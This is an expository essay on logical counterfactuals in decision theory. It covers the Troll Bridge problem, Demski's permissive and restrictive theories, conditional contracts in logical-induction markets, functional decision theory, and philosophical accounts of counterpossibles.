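Suppose that the market starts out favouring the physical hypothesis. If the agent is nearly certain to take both boxes, P is close to zero, and two-boxing is worth about 1 under both hypotheses. One-boxing has a different value under each, but the agent isn't going to try it. If the agent instead decides to one-box as an experiment and becomes nearly certain that it will, P approaches one, and one-boxing is worth about 10 under both hypotheses. So the agent can't learn much about which hypothesis is right by taking an action that it fully expected to take.

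The agent seems likely to learn more when it is unsure what it will do, which can happen if the value of possible information makes up for the dollar it would lose by taking one box. At P = ½, the physical hypothesis values one box at $5 and both boxes at $6. Taking one box pays $10 and taking both pays $1, so the logical hypothesis is right whichever action the agent takes. Traders who bet on the physical hypothesis should therefore lose their money.

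Counterfactual and conditional values can differ because the market also keeps a price for the action not taken. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10. The axiom now requires the counterfactual value of one-boxing to be 10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But the agent has also learned that it took one box, so P is now one, and the physical hypothesis also gives 10 for one-boxing, with 11 for two-boxing. The agent can never observe what two-boxing would have paid in that round, so nothing refutes the 11.

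A trader who bets on the logical hypothesis therefore gains on the bet about one action and loses on the bet about the other. Suppose the prices follow the physical hypothesis, and at P = ½ this trader bets, with equal stakes, that one box will pay more than 5 and both boxes less than 6. If the agent takes one box, the price for one box rises from 5 to 10, so the trader gains 5, and the price for both boxes rises from 6 to 11, so the trader loses 5. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the prices fall to 0 and 1, and the trader again gains 5 and loses 5. Demski suspects that no cleverer strategy could profit, but he leaves the question open. Conditional bets would give a different result, because the market would refund any bet about an action the agent didn't take.

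Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's refusal to learn. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it may suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave out the $10 if the agent ever took one box for the money. No experiment can refute this suspicion, since the agent observes one-boxing only in experiments.

Demski grants that an agent in such a world couldn't learn, but he doesn't think this possibility justifies a learning method that favours the physical hypothesis forever in ordinary Newcomb problems. He wants an agent to be able to learn the values of the $5 and $10 bills by trying them, and thinks the same feature of the permissive theory hinders this. He expects that any guarantee that a permissive agent will learn successfully would have to exclude Newcomb-like problems, and that an agent that foresaw such a problem would want to rewrite itself to use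 a different theory.

Because the agent fails to learn, it also remains exploitable. Whenever P is near one half, one-boxing has a counterfactual value of about 5 and a conditional value of 10, so a bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket on the difference and buy it back for less. The agent can lose money this way round after round without violating the permissive axiom.

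## A counterfactual that does not follow from a proof

Demski wants an agent that can cross the bridge, as the permissive agent can, without losing money to the bookmaker. These aims seem to conflict. The agent's counterfactual values must equal its conditional values to protect it from the bookmaker, but conditional values have to follow a proof, and the agent can cross the bridge only if its counterfactual values don't have to. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the two kinds of value should agree in the situations an agent really faces, but may disagree inside a hypothetical argument about the agent. This is possible only if the agent doesn't calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional beliefs.

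This requires a rule that a proof of B→A need not make cf(A|B) equal 1. Here cf(A|B) is a number, the agent's confidence that A would hold if B did, whereas the permissive theory treats it as a sentence with a probability. Demski had used the two interchangeably. When a commenter questioned this, he admitted that it might be a mistake, because it resembles Stalnaker's thesis, which Lewis's proof undermines. The difference matters mainly for sentences that contain other counterfactuals, which the agent at the bridge doesn't need.

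Conditional probability doesn't obey this rule, since a proof of B→A makes P(A|B) equal to 1 whenever P(B) is above zero. If the agent proved that crossing leads to an explosion and still expected to get 10 by crossing, the bookmaker could exploit the discrepancy. Demski argues that the agent never proves this.

### Why the gap stays hypothetical

Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional values are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it acts on the counterfactual values. If the agent proved "A = cross → U = −10", its conditional value for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual value could remain at 10, and the agent could cross because of that value. Crossing therefore wouldn't imply that its logic is faulty, so the Troll Bridge argument fails at the same step as it does for the permissive agent.

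The agent therefore crosses and gets 10. This makes "A = cross → U = −10" false, so a sound logic can't prove it, and the conditional value also stays at 10. The two values differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false, so a bookmaker can't place bets in a situation where they differ.

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses and its counterfactual and conditional values differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem impossible to solve. An EDT agent doesn't cross, and this troll would punish any agent that chose differently, so it would no longer make sense to say that the agent could just cross safely.

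One reader worried about a different weakness. Demski's theory keeps the permissive axiom that cf(A|B) and B together imply A, so logic still constrains its counterfactuals to some extent. If the agent has proved that crossing gives −10, the axiom implies that "it would get 10 by crossing" and "it crosses" can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most one. With payoffs of 10 and −10, the agent crosses only if it gives the first statement a probability above one half, so it must give the second a probability below one half. It would have to cross while thinking that it probably wouldn't. This is consistent, so it doesn't restore the troll's argument. But an agent that could infer its choice with certainty from its own values couldn't be in this position, so the proposal seems to need an agent that is somewhat uncertain about itself.

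The example also starts with two sets of values that happen to agree. Demski wants a theory, which he calls "restrictive" in contrast to the permissive one, that explains why they agree. Its axioms should make counterfactual and conditional values approach each other as the agent gains experience, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. He expects a lasting difference between them to give the agent a reason to experiment. He claims that if the agent cares enough about the future and isn't afraid of irreversible disasters, it will try crossing repeatedly, and its expectations will come to match what happens. He hasn't proved this, and the permissive agent's failure to learn in the repeated Newcomb problem shows that the claim needs stronger axioms or a different kind of bet.

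### The conditional contract

Demski's main candidate is a new kind of bet for the logical-induction market. In an ordinary market, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A trader can bet on A given B by buying a share in "A and B" and enough shares in "not B" to get the stake back if B is false.

Suppose that the market gives a probability of 50% to the agent's crossing and 5% to "the agent crosses and the bridge explodes". The conditional probability of an explosion is then 10%. A trader who wants to bet on an explosion, given a crossing, buys one share in "crosses and explodes" for 5 cents and a tenth of a share in "doesn't cross" for another 5 cents. The results are:

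| What happens | What the trader gets for 10 cents |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and the bridge explodes | $1 |
| The agent crosses safely | nothing |
| The agent doesn't cross | 10 cents back |

Now suppose a proof of "cross → explosion" appears. A share in "the agent crosses safely" becomes worthless, so a share in "crosses and explodes" is worth the same as a share in "crosses", which is 50 cents. The conditional probability of an explosion given crossing is therefore 1. An agent that relies on this probability will refuse to cross, as in the original problem.

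In a comment under his post, Demski suggests combining the two parts into a single contract that traders can't split. This conditional contract has the same payoffs, but it has its own price, and the market settles it only after the agent has either crossed or stayed away. A trader who buys the contract because of the proof profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If the agent stays away, the trader gets the stake back. Demski hopes the price can therefore stay low despite the proof.

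The rule could lead an agent to ignore useful proofs as well as harmful ones. An agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills can prove that taking the $10 pays 10, and would be foolish to ignore the proof. Demski answers that the market may learn that a proof of B→A usually makes the contract on A given B a good bet. The market could still make an exception for the bridge if crossing never leads to an explosion in practice.

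Refunds should also help the market learn in the repeated Newcomb problem, because a trader who bets on the logical hypothesis would keep its gains on the action the agent takes. But a refund provides no evidence about what the other action would have paid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as a general difficulty and shows that an agent guided by a logical inductor may fail to settle on the $10 even in the problem with the two bills.

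An agent using these contracts probably still needs the chicken rule, because a contract that is certain to be refunded can't guide the choice of an action. The rule helped cause the Troll Bridge problem, but it doesn't bring the problem back in Demski's version. There, the agent could also have crossed because the contracts favoured crossing, which would be a good reason, so it doesn't follow that the bridge explodes.

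The proposal also requires an unusual view of conditional probability. Some philosophers reject P(A and B)/P(B) as its definition because they want to allow conditions with probability zero. Demski notes that they still accept the formula whenever P(B) is above zero, whereas his contracts would have to violate it even then.

Breaking it creates a problem that binding the parts together doesn't seem to solve. Suppose that the proof has appeared and the contract still costs 10 cents. A trader can buy the contract and sell ordinary shares with matching payoffs, one share in "crosses and explodes" for 50 cents and a tenth of a share in "doesn't cross" for 5 cents. The payoffs cancel out whatever the agent does, and the trader keeps 45 cents. A market that eliminates guaranteed profits would push the contract's price up to $1, and the agent would again refuse to cross. The price gap exists only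 under the supposition that there is a proof, but the reply to the troll works only if the gap remains under that supposition. So a working version would have to restrict this trade somehow.

Demski said the idea "sounds like a huge hack" and that he hadn't constructed a complete solution. He thought somebody might already have worked out something similar for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He also suspected that this earlier version responded to proofs in the way he wanted to avoid.

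### A troll that checks the counterfactuals

The strongest objection to Demski's proposal comes from a commenter who asked how the agent should arrive at its counterfactuals. An agent does well at the bridge if it believes unshakeably that it would get 10 by crossing, but this belief isn't a method of reasoning. Suppose the agent instead works out its counterfactuals in some system X. A troll that checks whether PA is consistent may no longer be a problem, because the agent doesn't act on what PA proves. But another troll could blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent.

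Let R be the statement that if the agent crossed, it would get −10. The agent takes the action with the highest utility that X proves it would yield, and X proves that not crossing would yield 0. With the steps in the same order as in the original proof, the argument in X is:

1. Suppose that X proves R.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it does this only if X proves that crossing would give 10 or 0.
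3. X has now proved two different utilities for crossing, so it refutes crossing. It then proves every statement about what crossing would lead to, including that it would give 10.
4. X can verify that it proves this and that the agent therefore crosses. So X both refutes and proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. The supposition that the agent crosses has led to U = −10. X therefore concludes that if the agent crossed, it would get −10, which is R.
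7. So X proves that if R is provable in X, then R is true. By Löb's theorem for X, it proves R, and the agent doesn't cross.

The third step of this argument requires X to combine the consequences of a supposition and to let an impossible supposition imply everything. The fourth and seventh steps require X to describe the agent's code and its own proofs well enough for Löb's theorem to hold. The sixth requires X to treat whatever follows from supposing an action as what would happen if the agent took it.

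The commenter finds it reasonable that counterfactual worlds should be closed under inference, at least as far as the agent can infer. If crossing would make the agent wet, and being wet would make it cold, the agent should be able to conclude that crossing would make it cold. Keeping X formally separate from PA doesn't help, because the agent still acts on X's conclusions and proofs in X can use that fact. For the argument to fail, X has to lack some property that PA has. But if there is a good reason to drop that property, the commenter asks why we shouldn't use a logic without it for everything.

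The best property to drop seems to be the one the sixth step relies on. It lets us use the inference Eisenstat criticised, from the crossing back to its cause, to work out what would happen if the agent crossed. An intervention would block that inference. But the agent's output follows from its code by arithmetic, so the output cannot differ while the code and the arithmetic stay the same. An objector can fairly ask for an account of suppositions that require it to.

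Demski replies that X can be extremely weak. He thinks rational agents' counterfactuals have to satisfy only a few constraints, and that counterfactuals about logic may violate logic. He wants to reduce the influence of proofs only on the agent's choice of action, while the rest of the agent respects them fully. This answers the commenter's question about using a single logic, because the agent's ordinary beliefs would lose something if it gave up PA's rules everywhere.

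However, such a weak X does very little to determine which counterfactuals are right. Demski concedes that he has only made the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing. He thinks that if the troll's argument is bad reasoning, he should be able to state a rule that excludes it, but he has none to propose. The commenter points out that an agent could just as well start with the belief that crossing gives −10, and would never see any evidence against it. In both cases, the designer has put the answer into the agent's initial beliefs.

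A weak X can also become stronger as the agent learns. A system that doesn't use proofs may still learn to reason in a way that closely resembles logic, and a troll could punish whatever corresponds to inconsistency in that reasoning. Demski calls this "a serious concern". A learner with no built-in logic has no obvious problem at the bridge, but it will be vulnerable if it comes to trust something like PA strongly enough. Demski's own proposal could also fail if the wrong traders started with most of the market's wealth.

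The commenter would prefer a method that makes the decision to cross depend only on the agent's independent beliefs about whether PA is consistent. This modest standard seems sensible. Eisenstat had taken a similar view in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He allowed that the right beliefs about what would happen might give some probability to both payoffs, but objected to being certain of the less intuitive one.

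Demski hopes that a theorem about learning would provide further protection. The agent in Troll Bridge stays trapped because it never crosses and so never sees what happens. If he could prove that agents of some type always test an action when their counterfactual and conditional values differ, he would rule out a range of similar problems, whatever the troll checks. The commenter doubts that such theorems show much, since a method usually turns out to be optimal by the standard of its own initial beliefs. Demski replies that some guarantees are stronger. For example, Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, never does much worse than any predictor a computer could run. He has no comparable theorem for his own theory.

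### Other ways to build the agent

An earlier post, *Passing Troll Bridge*, keeps ordinary conditional probabilities and changes how the market responds to proofs. In its version of the problem, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent is exploring. One trader, called the enforcer, starts buying shares in a safe crossing when their price is below 51 cents, and has spent all its money by the time it reaches 50.5 cents. While the enforcer has money left, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses.

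In a standard logical inductor, a proof that crossing fails would defeat the enforcer. The market limits each trader's bets by the most it could lose in any case not yet ruled out. Once a sentence has a proof, betting on it carries no risk, so there is no limit. A trader with very little money could wait for the proof and then buy the largest number of shares it can name. The proof would therefore stop the agent from crossing, which is the step Löb's theorem needs.

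*Passing Troll Bridge* prevents this by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on the trader's wealth. The enforcer may then be able to keep the price up even after a proof appears, so it no longer follows that the agent would believe the proof. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit its slow response by rapidly increasing their bets on settled sentences. But *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that the market keeps all the good properties from the original paper on logical induction.

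The result depends on two further assumptions:

- The enforcer must not run out of money. Its opponents sell shares for at most 51 cents that pay $1 after a safe crossing, so they lose on average. The argument needs a theorem that a gambler in such a losing game is very unlikely to catch up with a much richer opponent. The post offers this as a conjecture, based on known results about gambler's ruin.
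- Reports of explosions must not reach the market disproportionately often compared with reports of safe crossings. If the market sees every result immediately, this condition holds.

The post calls its solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that a proper one would not use exploration. It makes a good case that an agent can keep most of logical induction's guarantees and still cross. But the solution relies on the market being slow to accept proofs, so accepting them sooner, which would seem to improve the agent's beliefs, could make its decisions worse. Demski's proposal would avoid this problem because the market could accept a proof at once without the proof determining the agent's choice.

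The modal fixed points method, which Slepnev published as cousin_it, does the reverse and defines "logical causality" as provable implication. It is meant for settings like arithmetic, where no sentence causes another to be true in the ordinary sense. In the simplest case, the agent is a sentence A that is true if and only if PA proves A→O, where O is the outcome the agent wants. If O is A itself, PA proves A→A, so A and O are both true. If O is "not A", then A is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so A is false and O is true. The agent gets the outcome it wants in both cases, though it can't if O is false by definition. This shows that provable implication can replace causation in some cases, but it doesn't help at the bridge, because the agent still acts on whatever implications it can prove.

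Demski's more recent work also uses ordinary conditional expectations. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent has no incentive to modify itself. Their agents follow versions of updateless decision theory and evaluate an action a by the expected utility given "I do a". An agent that hasn't worked out its own policy can use this expected utility without conditioning on something it knows to be true or false.

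They sketch a proof that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. An agent that makes each choice separately needs a further assumption, that its choices don't get stuck in a bad combination. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, so it may end up with only $5, which could give it a reason to modify itself.

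These results support Demski's view that counterfactual values should match conditional ones, since Demski and colleagues note that CDT recommends switching to another theory in Newcomb's problem. But neither proof uses a separate counterfactual, so the results don't test his rule about proofs. The assumption about outward behaviour also seems to exclude a troll that punishes only exploration, because identical-looking crossings could then have different payoffs. Demski and colleagues hope to avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem posed for earlier work on self-modification, citing Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Troll Bridge is a reason for caution, because a probabilistic agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves can still fall for a Löbian argument.

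Another open question is how soon a limited agent would find such an argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of unsolved problems, asks how long the shortest proof of a statement P can be, given a proof of "□P→P" with a known number of symbols. A precise answer could help show how long an agent at the bridge would have to search before it proved that crossing is disastrous. The survey suggests first building two small proof-searching agents and recording the lowest search limit at which they cooperate.

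Later readers of Demski's 2021 post asked whether anyone had completed the mathematics. One reader described a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to let an agent cross the bridge and to make conditional and counterfactual values agree. The reader first said that an agent using the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, then added that the answer depends on how the problem is set up. The theory wasn't fully formal and didn't cover learning, which Demski's proposal uses to explain why the two values should agree.

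## Supposing an action that mathematics rules out

A person who takes a $5 bill could have taken a $10 bill instead, but if a program takes the $5 bill, its code makes "A = 10", the statement that it takes the $10 bill, a false statement of arithmetic. Such statements are false in every possible world. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Demski's permissive theory lets an agent believe almost anything about its counterpossibles. To say which counterpossibles are correct, we need an account of what it means to suppose something impossible.

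Lewis's nearest-worlds account doesn't determine which payoff would follow from an output of 10. No possible world contains this program with that output, so his definition makes cf(U = 10 | A = 10) automatically true, along with cf(U = 0 | A = 10) and the counterfactual for every other payoff. In fact, when the antecedent is a mathematical statement, his counterfactual always has the same truth value as material implication. If the antecedent is false, both are true whatever the consequent is, and if the antecedent is true, both are true exactly when the consequent is.

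So replacing B→A with a standard counterfactual brings back the vacuous truths that caused the trouble. It also makes Gibbard and Harper's formula give some actions a value higher than any possible payoff. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent is certain that its program outputs 5. The three counterfactuals about taking the $10, one for each payoff, all have probability one, so the causal value of taking it is 0 + 5 + 10 = 15. Any other action the agent knows its program doesn't output, such as burning both bills, also has a value of 15.

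We could avoid the impossibility by supposing something different about the machine instead of the program. A computer can malfunction and print "10" when its program says 5, and one of Lewis's small miracles could cause this. But a malfunction in one machine doesn't change what the same program does elsewhere. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a copied program, the prediction would stay the same, and the agent would take both boxes. To make the copy change along with the agent, we have to suppose that the program itself has a different output.

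### Is every counterpossible true?

Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses the standard logic of counterfactuals to explain how people know what is possible and what is necessary. On his account, we can discover that something is impossible by supposing it and finding that a contradiction would follow. Williamson's principles require vacuism because, if whatever follows logically from a supposition would also be true, then a supposition that leads to a contradiction leads to everything.

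Mathematical practice seems to support him. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, cites the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and the result would lead to a prime greater than all of them. Mathematicians accept such a conditional whenever the "then" part can be derived from the "if" part, even if the "then" part is a contradiction, but everything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood.

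The case against vacuism rests on pairs of examples such as these, about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, point out that both conditionals are true on Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, although the one about the children seems false. An example from computer science is closer to the case of a program. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. If P were equal to NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail. This conditional would still seem right, and its opposite wrong,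 even after somebody proved that P ≠ NP.

A vacuist can reply that people normally treat "if B, A" and "if B, not A" as rivals. This habit is reliable when B is possible, so people carry it over to impossible suppositions, where it misleads them. The reply may be right about the English word "would", but it doesn't help a program that has to compare two bills. If vacuism is true, the program should be guided by some relation other than the ordinary counterfactual, and we still have to say what that relation is.

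### Impossible worlds

In 1997, Daniel Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. On his account, a counterpossible is true if its "then" part holds at the nearest impossible worlds where its "if" part holds. Nolan also suggested that every possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible world, so ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) places a 2018 reply to Williamson by Francesco Berto and co-authors in the same family of accounts. One worry about these accounts is that they give up useful rules of inference. Rohan French showed in 2024 that they lose less than it seems, because one can recover every theorem of the vacuist's logic by reading its counterfactuals as claims that apply only when the "if" part is possible.

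These accounts allow cf(U = 10 | A = 10) to be true and cf(U = 0 | A = 10) to be false. But Nolan's rule only ranks impossible worlds after possible ones. To get the right answer about the two bills, we also have to rank the impossible worlds among themselves, with the world where the program takes the $10 and gets 10 ahead of the one where it takes the $10 and gets nothing.

Huang and Wen divide up the impossible worlds further. They think earlier accounts lump together two sorts of impossibility. "Water is not H₂O" conflicts with the nature of water, but we can still reason about it with ordinary logic. An outright contradiction leaves us with no logic to reason with. Their system therefore has three layers of worlds, and the "if" part determines where to look:

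| Supposition | Where to look | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| I missed the bus | Worlds that are possible in the full sense | Logic, and facts such as that water is H₂O |
| Water is some other substance, XYZ | Any world that obeys classical logic | Logic, but not every fact about the nature of things |
| Hobbes squared the circle | Worlds where logic can fail | Only the supposition itself |

In the third layer, each sentence is true or false by stipulation, so "A and B" can be true at a world where A is false. The basic system also allows a supposition to have no suitable world, which would make the counterpossible empty again. An extended system, SCP1, rules this out by requiring at least one world for every supposition. Huang and Wen prove that their rules yield exactly the valid formulas of each system, and that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula is valid.

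This is of limited help to a program. If we treat "A = 10" like squaring the circle, we have to look at worlds where logic can fail. In such a world, "A = 10" and the world program's rule "A = 10 → U = 10" may both be true without "U = 10" being true. SCP1 also doesn't guarantee that any counterpossible is false, because the selected world could be one where every sentence is true, and then the supposition still implies everything. Huang and Wen say that the claim about the sick children is false unless the model contains a real connection between the circle and the cure, but whoever builds the model has to put in the connections.

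Putting "A = 10" in the middle layer might work better. The system treats simple sentences as units with no internal structure, so "A = 10" can be true at a world where the system's logic holds. The agent could then infer U = 10 from the world program's rule. But it would have to keep that rule while dropping the part of arithmetic that implies its code outputs 5, and the system doesn't specify which mathematical facts to keep.

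### A graph and a proof search

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to define the best action available to any given program in any given world. The definition need not be practical to compute, but it should determine what would have happened if the program had chosen differently.

One approach starts from the causal models that causal decision theorists use and adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, arrows run from this node to both players' moves, so setting the node to an action sets both moves to that action.

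The same method can handle an imperfect copy. Suppose the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and makes the opposite move otherwise. The payoffs are still 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The agent then expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. The graph needs an extra node for whatever determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's move.

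For the five-and-ten problem, the graph is trivial, with an arrow from the agent's output to the payoff. Setting the output to 10 gives a payoff of 10. The spurious proof doesn't arise, because setting the output node disconnects it from the agent's code. Setting the node is the intervention on logical facts that Eisenstat found missing from proof search.

But Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for drawing the graph. Such a method would have to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Finding exact copies isn't enough, as the 80% opponent shows. They also don't know how a change to one algorithm's output should affect algorithms that are merely correlated with it, such as another agent's rough model of the first agent. We can draw the arrows by hand for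 the two bills only because we already know what depends on what.

In their other attempt, Soares and Fallenstein use proofs to find the dependencies. They search from the best outcome down, as the agent at the bridge does, but they also apply the search to other programs.

Their example is a program that always outputs Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The search starts with the outcome 3. PA easily proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it therefore reports Med as the best action, although High is better.

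As we saw, a program that runs this search on itself avoids the mistake. So the method can guide some agents' choices, but it isn't a general standard for judging them. It also requires a proof of a definite outcome, and such a proof may not exist in a world with chance events. To calculate expected utility there, the agent would have to condition on a statement such as "A = 10" when its probability is zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a program output something it doesn't output, and admit that the question may not be meaningful.

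### Functional decision theory

The same problem affects functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present as a rival to CDT and EDT. An agent following FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other to show 7,336, but someone who imagined one working calculator showing a different sum would have to imagine the other doing the same. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence.

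FDT's calculation has the same form as CDT's:

FDT value of a = the expected utility after setting "the output of my decision function" to a

CDT instead sets the node for the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on the output of the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. Unlike EDT, FDT recommends smoking in Smoking Lesion. The lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function, so the probability of cancer is the same whichever output the agent considers.

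FDT is controversial for other reasons too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, FDT still tells her to leave the $1,000 behind, because if her function's output were "take both boxes", the predictor would probably have left the large box empty. Schwarz calls such advice "insane", since the million is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents who would take both boxes almost never see the million, and that even a causal decision theorist would commit in advance to taking one box if she could.

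FDT needs counterpossibles because a fixed function can't have a different output on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of them. They would like an operation that revises an agent's beliefs to fit the supposition that any given mathematical sentence is true. With it, we could work out, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operation, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what. FDT therefore chooses correctly between the two bills for the same reason as the graph of Soares and Fallenstein, and it also leaves open how to construct such a graph.

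Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But they don't yet know which, whereas an agent that knows its program outputs 5 has to suppose something it knows to be impossible when it considers another output. A better comparison is the example of P and NP after a proof, when mathematicians would be supposing the opposite of what they knew.

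Schwarz adds that such a supposition leaves open what else would change. Say that FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose that it outputs A in the first, it is unclear whether it still outputs B′ in the second. If it doesn't, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

### "Whatever algorithm I have"

Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, argues that most agents following FDT don't need counterpossibles. The phrase "my algorithm" can be read in two ways, like "the number on my lottery ticket". If that number is 7, then 7 couldn't have been even, but the number on my ticket could have been, because I could have bought a different ticket. Likewise, the function that describes my actual decision-making couldn't have had a different output, but my algorithm could have, because I could have had a different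 algorithm.

Supposing "my algorithm outputs one-boxing" is then an ordinary supposition about a possible world. Kocurek thinks that on this reading FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in Smoking Lesion and staying put in Death in Damascus, as intended. This reading also suits humans better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes how they decide. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

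The reply works well for the two bills. The agent considers a possible world where it has an algorithm that takes the $10, and in the most obvious such world it gets $10.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a related idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They objected that the predictor is predicting her actual function, so to keep the prediction in line with her choice, she must imagine the predictor acting as if that function had a different output, which is again a counterpossible. Kocurek can answer that if her algorithm had been different, a predictor who studied her would have found the different one. This answer seems right for all three of his cases, because the prediction depends on what she is like. It is less convincing for a twin on the other side of the universe who happens to compute the same function. If her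 algorithm had been different, the twin's would presumably have been the same, so she no longer has FDT's reason to cooperate.

Kocurek makes an exception for an agent who is certain that she would still have her actual algorithm even if its output were different. He mentions a person who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or from brain scans, and a decision theorist who is sure she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. He thinks the assumption may also be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code, the agents for which FDT was developed. Proof-based agents are of this kind.

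The exception may be narrower than this suggests. Someone who knows that her ticket says 7 can still suppose that it says 8, and a program that knows its code can likewise suppose that it has different code. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares hold the agent's code fixed under every supposition without explaining why. Kocurek notes that holding it fixed also conflicts with Nolan's rule that possible worlds are always nearer than impossible ones. Under that rule, the nearest world where "my algorithm" outputs 10 is a possible one where I have a different algorithm.

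### Probabilities on an impossible supposition

For agents who do hold their code fixed, there is a further difficulty about probability. Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities would still obey the usual rules after she supposed something impossible. The argument, applied to the program that takes the $5, is:

1. Suppose that the program outputs 10. On this supposition, "A = 10" has probability one.
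2. The agent should stay certain of elementary arithmetic, including the axioms of PA. If she no longer knew whether 0 = 1, she couldn't calculate anything.
3. Those axioms imply that the program outputs 5, and so that A ≠ 10.
4. Whatever follows from certainties must itself be certain. So "A ≠ 10" also has probability one.
5. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one, and here they add up to two.

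This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to base FDT on a theorem by James Joyce about preferences and expected utility, and the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent with coherent probabilities.

Kocurek replies that the argument confuses what words like "not" and "or" mean for the agent under the supposition with what they mean for the theorist who describes her. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist may give "A or not A" a probability below one, using her own meanings of "not" and "or". The theorist can still describe her with ordinary probabilities by using the classical meanings, on which "A or not A" always has probability one.

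Supposing a contradiction works in the same way. Under the supposition, "A and not A" can have probability one in the agent's sense of the words and probability zero in the theorist's. The rules of probability apply to the words in the theorist's sense, so they still hold. Kocurek thinks of the supposition as a temporary change in what some words mean. To judge a counterpossible, we look for interpretations of its words, together with possible worlds, that make the "if" part true, and check whether the "then" part is true too. We therefore don't need impossible worlds.

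This answers the charge of incoherence, but the agent still has to choose an interpretation. If the program's name refers to a different program, one that takes the $10, then "The program outputs 10" is true and the world program pays $10. If the numeral "10" instead stands for five, the same sentence is true, but the agent gets only $5. We would obviously reject the second interpretation, but mainly because we already know what taking a $10 bill leads to. Kocurek agrees that only some interpretations are reasonable, that context determines which, and that the problem "lingers" to this extent. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which rankings or graphs serve them best in typical situations.

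### Different code, or no fact at all

Jessica Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, doubts that anyone will find a good account of impossible suppositions, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her example is a robot that reads its own source code, code X, and then turns left. Later it simulates code X and finds that the code turns left. But the robot remembers feeling that it could have turned right. To keep that belief, it seems to need a world where code X turns right.

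One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had turned right. Before the robot chooses, it doesn't know what it will do and can ask what each action implies. Once it has worked out its choice, every implication from the other action is vacuously true. This view describes proof-based agents accurately and avoids impossible worlds.

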